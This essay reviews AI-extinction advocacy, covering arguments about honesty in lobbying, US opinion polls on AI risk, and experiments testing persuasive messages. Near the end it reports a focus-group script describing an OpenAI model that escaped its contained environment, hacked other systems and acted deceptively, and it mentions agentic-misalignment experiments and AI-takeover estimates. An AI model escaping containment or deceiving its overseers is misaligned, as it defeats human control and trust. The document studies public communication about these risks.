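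People who speak candidly also won't all give MIRI's message. One reader said that someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% can't honestly say "this should stop" without saying how, because a badly designed halt could make things worse. The reader compared this to Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone and should have thought harder about what would replace him. An honest person with that view would tell officials that the risk is serious and that the policy problem is unsolved.

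Other people's experience contradicts that of Soares. A commenter on the CeSIA essay with some knowledge of Washington couldn't name anyone who had won over a political operator by talking about superintelligence, but had succeeded by describing a terrorist cell that uses AI to make a virus. Another reader cited a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, in which extinction resonated least of the harms tested. The trial didn't test dinner conversations with officials, who may respond differently. The evidence that candour works best comes mostly from people who were already candid, and each of them saw only their own meetings.

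### Honesty and the right to know

Some advocates favour candour whether or not it works best. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They said people should be honest about AI even if honesty seemed to increase the chance of doom. They were criticising people who privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly supported "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models improve. Leahy and Alfour wrote that, because of this, they kept hearing that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

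The most popular reply was that the accusers had stretched the word "lie". Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't conceal that they would prefer $20. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, complained that several people had similarly insisted that lies of omission are not lies.

By the example's standard, many policy advocates are not lying as long as they don't conceal their views, but concealment was Leahy and Alfour's complaint. An expert who supports a modest rule without saying that they want a halt gives officials a false idea of expert opinion. That makes it harder for others to argue for a halt, whether or not the silence counts as a lie.

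A related argument is that the public has a right to be warned. A commenter on Clare's post wrote that the AI industry was imposing a risk of extinction on humanity "without our consent". If a factory might poison a town, the people who know about it should tell the residents, even if the residents can't close the factory. Elmore said that she felt wrong keeping warnings from the public when the experts weren't on track to solve the problem themselves. In her dialogue with Miles, she described everyone on Earth as a stakeholder and said that most people prefer to be cautious, though according to a later note, she was thinking of polls of Americans.

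Miles replied that people may be content to wait for AGI only because they don't know what it could do for them. A patient who has heard only about a drug's side effects can't make an informed decision to refuse it. Likewise, people have a right to hear about the possible benefits of AI and about the experts who think extinction very unlikely. Elmore was willing to give people a picture of AI "biased toward danger" because she had little time and put the warning first. That may be good campaigning, but it is hard to reconcile with an appeal to informed consent.

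The public's right to know is hard to dispute as a reason to publish honest estimates and answer questions frankly. It is a weaker reason for a campaign with a particular demand, because a government could fully respect the right by informing its citizens and letting them decide. It also does not show that a donor should pay for advertisements before anything else.

### Known measures and missing will

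The head of CeSIA argues that AI companies and governments already know of many safety measures they don't use, because few people in power think the danger is serious. An extra hour or euro will therefore do more good if spent on convincing more people in power that it is serious than on finding another measure.

Plenty of evidence shows that good ideas go unused. In SaferAI's 2024 ratings of how companies manage risk, the best company scored 35%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 59%. No government requires makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, although experts have recommended it for years and the Trump administration's AI plan mentions it. CeSIA's head also quotes Shlegeris, who said he knew of about 40 measures that would remove much of the danger, none especially hard, and that he had grown far more pessimistic about how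 many of them companies would adopt.

The essay describes political will as a series of levels that a policymaker can reach:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: believes in the existential risk.
- Level 2: actively pushes for safety.
- Level 3: keeps pushing at some political cost, or alone.

By mid-2026, forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, placing them at level 0 or above. CeSIA's head counted roughly three at level 3. One reader thought the scale's steps were too uneven and proposed eight steps that separate private concern from a public statement, and a public statement from action. CeSIA's head agreed. The eight-step version is more useful for judging a campaign because it distinguishes a signature from a commitment.

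The outreach is aimed at the 100 to 1,000 people around the world's leaders, including advisers, senior officials and prominent journalists. On this view, a president's opinion is roughly the average of what his advisers think. Political will also matters after a law passes, because officials who don't see the danger are unlikely to punish a company that breaks the rules.

The essay illustrates the stakes with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort, and at 7% if countries enforce a strong agreement and slow down. He then said in a comment that he now expected a much smaller improvement, and the second figure in the essay is now 19%. This lowers the agreement's estimated reduction in risk from 38 percentage points to 26.

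Even a 26-point reduction in risk would be an enormous gain, but it doesn't show how people should spend their next hour of work. If a year of advocacy raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, it would reduce the risk by about 0.26 points. If the same people spent the year on research that cut the present path's 45% risk by a hundredth, or 0.45 points, research would be the better choice. If their research cut it by only a thousandth, advocacy would be much better. These gains are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A lack of political will may explain why good measures go unused, but it may also be so hard to change that extra advocacy achieves little.

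Some readers doubted that the known measures were good enough. One expected many current safety tests to fail on AI systems that keep learning after their release. Another noted that Shlegeris's list was meant for AI of roughly human ability. CeSIA's head agreed that the measures might not control a superintelligence, but replied that some of them, such as incident reports and outside testing, would also reveal when the others had stopped working. Companies are unlikely to volunteer that information, so governments would have to require it. This is a good answer, and it makes the case for advocacy depend less on the measures being sufficient.

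Research and advocacy also depend on each other more than the essay's title implies. CeSIA's head uses the "agentic misalignment" experiments in every presentation to policymakers because they show that leading models could be dangerous. The essay acknowledges that CeSIA would benefit if money shifted towards advocacy, but another experiment of that quality might make every advocate more effective.

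### Giving up on politicians

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) accepted the case for telling the public but rejected the case for briefing politicians. Ruthenis relied on public opinion research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time. Ruthenis thought that AI researchers and technology enthusiasts online had already made up their minds. Ruthenis thought the same of Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance, and believed that they ran the relevant parts of the US government and would suppress any dissent below them.

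Most of the general public thought AI meant chatbots, and that programmers had written and understood all of the code. Ruthenis suggested reaching them through newspapers, popular podcasts and comedians, or through a presidential candidate in 2028 who ran to raise the subject rather than to win. PauseAI's protests seemed premature, because a bad first impression would make people harder to persuade later.

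The research supports briefing ordinary legislators more than it supports avoiding them. If many have never heard the argument, as Alfour and CeSIA's head report, a first conversation should influence them. Ruthenis's judgement was about the leaders of one government, and the signatures in Britain and the statements in Congress since then show that it doesn't hold for politicians in general. It could still be right about the few people who control American AI policy.

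The public may also be harder to reach than Ruthenis hoped. One reader described employees whose managers had bought them ChatGPT subscriptions and raised their targets by 40%. The employees were sick of AI and thought it was a scam, so a campaigner who told them it was improving quickly sounded like their managers. They might gladly vote for a law against AI companies without believing any of the claims about superintelligence.

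How far outreach can treat the public and policymakers as separate audiences depends on how quickly politicians respond to voters. CeSIA's head regards the two as mostly independent, because a round table can reach the most important officials long before a change in public opinion does. A reader objected that elected officials must win the next election and their advisers answer to them, so public concern is one of the main influences on what officials believe. Ruthenis, whose plan was to stop trying to convince politicians directly and let frightened voters give them a reason to act, would probably agree with the reader.

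## Opinion polls: what the public already thinks

Many Americans already share AI safety campaigners' concerns, but few treat AI as a top political issue. When asked in September 2026, most said AI was developing too fast, and nearly three-quarters said they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. But a few months earlier, only 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues.

### What Americans tell pollsters

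*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the interviews between 24 and 28 September 2026. The centre uses a probability-based panel, meaning it selects people at random. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members signed up themselves and may differ from everyone else.

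About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The same person can have both worries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*.

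Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". That wording is mild, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still think it very unlikely. Asked which of two dangers worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. So perhaps a third of Americans worry more about the danger that MIRI and ControlAI campaign about than about people misusing AI.

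Support for AI safety rules is so broad that some poll questions about it are nearly useless. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans wanted AI safety to be subject to rules. Answers about who should write the rules were more informative. The government was chosen by 54%, and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy non-profit that TIME describes as arguing for "a more cautious path", surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. In AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These figures are probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements read to them. But when AIPI asked roughly the same questions as neutral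 pollsters, it got similar answers. It found 56% more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults the same month. AIPI's views probably affected which questions it asked more than how it counted the answers.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) draws this conclusion about AI from five surveys. The size of the positive minority depends on the answer options, because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were mainly excited.

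An Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that AI products made 63% of American adults nervous. Opinion is different in much of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. Wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Campaigners who want an international agreement therefore can't assume that the public in other countries is as nervous as the American public.

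### What happens when caution has a price

Pollsters often ask whether people want AI companies to be careful, without mentioning the trade-offs. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is a typical example. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 67% favoured it.

Other pollsters have mentioned a possible downside of slowing AI in their questions. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) presented both sides, including the claim that faster AI would improve lives and make economies richer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that asked people to choose between being careful and staying ahead of countries like China. A poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes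 on AI* (2025) came close to asking a leading question, since it offered a choice between getting AI right and rushing it at the risk of mistakes.

| Pollster or report | Cautious option | Cost named in the question | Chose caution | Chose the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause | None | 67% | 16% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow AI down | Better lives and a richer economy | 47% | 24% |
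| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Falling behind countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| The Daily Beast, 2025 | Get AI right first | Slower progress | 77% | 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |

In all five questions, more people chose caution than the alternative, but most of the downsides of caution they were offered are hardly downsides. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would count slower development as a benefit. Support for caution was lowest on the one question that mentioned prosperity, although that question is also the oldest, and 29% of people took neither side. None of the five mentioned a downside that a family would notice, such as a delayed cancer drug.

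The alternative can matter even more. AIPI asked the same sample to choose between different pairs of policies. Respondents preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban therefore differed by 42 percentage points. AIPI found the same pattern with identical wording when it asked about banning local data centres. Support for that ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

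PauseAI could accurately quote the 63%, and its opponents the 21%. AIPI interprets the results as people rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for a ban. That fits CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents were less moderate. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

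### Why so few people put AI first

The Argument, an online political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't list it as a political priority. About 2% thought extinction likely and did list AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen listed it. Rounding makes these fractions approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a political priority.

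This seems to conflict with Gabriel Alfour's view that people naturally care once they learn of a threat to their lives. He could reply that answering a pollster isn't the same as understanding the danger, and some of the 27% had probably never considered the question. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. Others may believe in the danger but feel helpless. The truck driver in Minnesota said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Explaining the risk might help people who haven't thought about it, but people who feel helpless need to hear what they could do.

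Even the 6% may be too high. If the voters The Argument polled chose from a list, seeing AI on it would have reminded them of the subject, and an open question about the country's most important problem would probably have given a lower figure.

Some questions about voting make AI look much more important. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards. But the pollster had raised the subject, and respondents didn't have to give up a candidate they liked on taxes or abortion. A politician who reads both polls could reasonably support some safeguards but campaign on other issues.

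Jain thinks this could change suddenly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

### The 2023 baseline

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a few weeks after the first open letter calling for a pause. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI, 42% chose nuclear war, and 8% chose a pandemic, the next least popular choice after AI. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for within fifty.

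The Rethink Priorities poll also shows why answers about "concern" are hard to interpret. That month, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might mean that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. So it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

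In 2023, 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected more good than harm from AI, and 31% expected more harm than good. By Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll the balance had reversed, with 53% expecting more harm in their day-to-day lives and 34% more good. The two polls asked different questions, and answers on this topic are unusually sensitive to wording. In early 2023 another pollster described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found only 9% expecting more good than harm. The figures on speed are steadier. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% thought AI was developing too fast in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026, and AP-NORC found 64% in September.

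AI's rank among possible causes of extinction may not have changed much since 2023. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adults that August, 16% named AI when they could choose up to three causes. That can't be compared directly with the 4% who chose AI in 2023, when respondents could choose only one. But nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids still ranked above AI.

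Rethink Priorities also asked people why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. An earlier survey had found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the written explanations of those who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
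|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of doing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many respondents objected more to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than to the claim that AI is dangerous. One answered, "It's not nuclear war bad". Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more, and many respondents mentioned climate change. A campaigner might have won some of these people over by dropping the comparison, but the comparison also makes clear that the speaker means extinction rather than job losses.

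The people who said "not yet" are the most likely to have changed their minds since, because their objection depended on what AI could do in 2023. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Improvements in AI are less likely to have persuaded those who thought people would always be able to program it or switch it off. Many of the 86% who told AIPI they wanted a guaranteed off switch may assume that building one is easy.

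### Party and age

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls differ on how far the parties have separated. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. In a poll from the end of May (YouGov, 2026), Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was wide on a different question in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September.

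| Pollster or report | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Want a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
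| YouGov | September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow | September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The Republican lead in August 2025 fits Dean Ball's remark that "AI doomers" were more at home on the right, but part of that lead comes from the poll's format. Respondents could pick only three answers, and 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

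The partisan gap on the speed of AI was 5 points in early summer and 22 in September. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so some of the increase may come from their methods. The parties may also have moved apart over the summer. President Trump was opposing a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and Republican voters could have followed him. One pollster asking the same question repeatedly would show whether opinion was shifting.

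So far Democrats and Republicans differ more over how worried to be about AI than over what the government should do. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of each party wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In AIPI's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls for AI. International coordination on standards was less popular, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour, which is weak support for a treaty. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue yet. When AP-NORC asked which would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

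Polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. AIPI found 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those over 64. But AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of AI. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March also found more negative views among the young, with 53% of adults under 30 giving a negative answer about AI, compared with 32% of those over 64. AP-NORC's random sample deserves more trust than AIPI's opt-in one, and a campaign would probably be wrong to dismiss young people because of AIPI's figures.

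### What a trend can prove

Concern about AI is higher than it was two years ago, and campaigns about AI risk have grown over the same period, but the full series of polls doesn't fit well with the idea that the campaigns raised concern. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in YouGov's April 2023 poll to 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, in a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. PauseAI, ControlAI and others were getting started during this decline. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The campaigns might have kept concern from falling further, but they clearly didn't outweigh everything else affecting opinion.

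Some apparent changes are too small to interpret. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The second survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the first had a similar margin, the margin on the difference would be about 2.5 points, so opinion may not have changed.

Where concern did rise, there are several other explanations. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. People who are angry about their power bills may answer every question about AI more gloomily, including questions about extinction.

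Using AI might also have changed people's minds. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If a fifth of the population moved from the second group to the first and took on its views, national concern would rise by about 5 points (a fifth of the 26-point gap) without any campaign. This estimate assumes that using AI causes the worry, but worried people might instead be more likely to try AI. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, heavy users were less negative about AI than non-users, though that question wasn't about extinction.

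September 2026 came close to a natural test of whether publicity about AI risk changes public opinion. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams backed the post and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. No advertising campaign on AI risk could expect that much attention. Yet when Quinnipiac polled Americans at the end of the month, the share who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. Concern about extinction may have risen, but a single poll on human survival can't show by how much.

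Since 2023, liberals have become 19 points more worried, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. This difference is a better clue to why concern rose than the national average. Better AI models don't explain it by themselves, because both groups could see them, and neither does a campaign that reached and persuaded both equally. Party loyalty is a more natural explanation, and so is anger at technology companies if it grew faster on the left. A campaign that mostly reached liberals would also fit, but its organisers would then have to worry that they had helped polarise the issue.

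## Experiments that test messages about AI risk

In most experiments, a single article or talk about AI risk makes some people more worried and more willing to support regulation. The change is usually small in experiments with a proper comparison group. In one large study, researchers questioned people again about two months later and found no remaining effect. Most of those who had told the researchers they would sign a petition about AI never signed it.

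Several of the tests that campaigners rely on had no comparison group. They surveyed the same people before and after the message, or asked readers whether they now felt more concerned.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics say the extinction message distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people (9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons) between February and June 2024. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

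Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

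The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase could have been due to chance.

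If extinction headlines distracted people, they should also have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The p-values in the table are adjusted for this. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

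| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
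| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was negative. It narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment. In the only change that clearly passed the threshold, readers of extinction headlines became slightly more worried about present harms.

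This is good evidence that people can worry about extinction without worrying less about present harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't treat present and existential risks as "either-or".

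### How far one article or talk moves people

Campaigners asked the simpler question of whether people who hear that AI could cause human extinction come to believe it. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) summarises ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw one news item, such as a CNN video of Stephen Hawking's warning or a 500-word Vox explainer. Before and after, they listed the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

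Depending on the group, 26% to 64% of people either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with an average of 40%. Across all 500 people, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

These figures probably overstate the effect. When people are asked to list possible causes of extinction just after watching a video about AI wiping out humanity, they can easily guess what the researcher has in mind. They might name AI without having changed their views. The 40% also includes people who moved towards AI without subtracting any who moved away from it.

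The groups were also small. A percentage from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, and two groups of that size must differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But if all ten groups had the same true response rate of 40%, chance would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the highest and lowest results. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items were probably more effective than others, or some audiences more receptive. Videos raised estimates more than articles did.

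*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an idea of how much people's answers change on their own. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, so counting only the increases would exaggerate the arguments' effect. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

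One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. People read that AI might threaten humanity, but the only reasoning that followed was that AI could contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates, and readers rated it the third most compelling. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number, perhaps because two of the buttons were for 5% or less.

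The polls were informal, and each argument had only about 45 readers. But the music argument is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people whether a text was convincing. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot of this kind. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked how it had changed their views. About 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

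Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and relatives, who knew what he hoped to find. The other 80 were recruited through Prolific, for a total of $125.71. The study had no control group that answered the questions without reading a text, and it didn't measure opinions beforehand. A story about gradually losing control of AI did best, and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals too literally did worst. But with only 25 readers per text, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

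Wilson also calculated an effect size of 0.228, conventionally a medium one, and took it as a sign that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But that statistic measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much people changed after reading any of them. The pilot therefore can't support his claim to have confirmed that public opinion is "highly tractable".

A talk might do more than a short text. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine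 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits Alfour and Ruthenis's view that people who have heard little about the danger are the easiest to influence. The expert row reflects only two people changing their minds, so it shows very little. Newcomers who spend an evening at a talk on extinction also aren't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left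 unconvinced. Soares was also an author of the study, though the survey was anonymous.

### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a better-designed experiment, run for her master's dissertation at Oxford, that compared messages with different emotional tones. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

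The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among its readers, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Each group had about 300 people, so that is roughly 27 people compared with 6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share of its readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hope article increased it most, although the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Roniger found that readers of the hope article thought regulation would work better and considered the article more credible. Readers of the fear article were the most supportive of a six-month pause. Both the fear and the hope article slightly increased people's intention to read more about the subject or talk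 about it.

The results suggest that campaigns for a pause and for a regulator might need different articles. One reader objected that Roniger had tested only one article per emotion, so something else about the texts could have caused the differences. Her explanation based on participants' emotions is also less certain than the comparison between groups, because she assigned the articles at random but not the emotions. People who already fear AI may both feel more frightened by an article and want more regulation. She warned that she had tested too many things without strong hypotheses and was reluctant to base firm recommendations on the study.

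### Experts, company bosses and a real incident

Campaigners often mention the eminent scientists who share their fears. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven at raising participants' estimates of the chance of disaster. One reader noticed that the text implied experts put that chance at around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%. A likely reason for the result, then, is that the experts' estimate reassured people. Naming one scientist with a much higher estimate could have the opposite effect, but the poll didn't test that.

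Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a script as they listen. In the first script, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

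The second script replaced the three men with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that making catastrophic risk plausible required a real example, and that this version persuaded both conservatives and liberals.

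Focus groups are good at showing how people talk about a subject, but Engagious gave no figures for the size of the effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, admitting that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The idea that incidents persuade better than authorities is plausible enough to deserve a randomised test, which would be cheap. The test would also bear on the argument about warning shots, because these participants had missed the incident when it happened and were horrified once somebody explained it.

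Party leaders may matter more than any of these messengers. Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk in AI than Democrats but were less supportive of regulating it, so making them more concerned might not win their support for a law. *How new issues become polarized* found that early AI policy won support from both sides partly because there were no established party cues (signals from party leaders about what to think). Those conditions are disappearing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had turned against them and Republicans had grown more favourable.

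None of the experiments described here told people where their party stood. A direct test would tell a random half of Republican participants that President Trump opposes a slowdown, then give everyone the same article about extinction. If the article worked only on those who weren't told Trump's view, results from 2023 and 2024 would be a poor guide to campaigning now. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, comes closer to this test, but it covers AI's economic and social consequences rather than extinction. It was due to run from August to November 2026, and it asks some participants to think about their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations.

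### Jobs and children, or extinction

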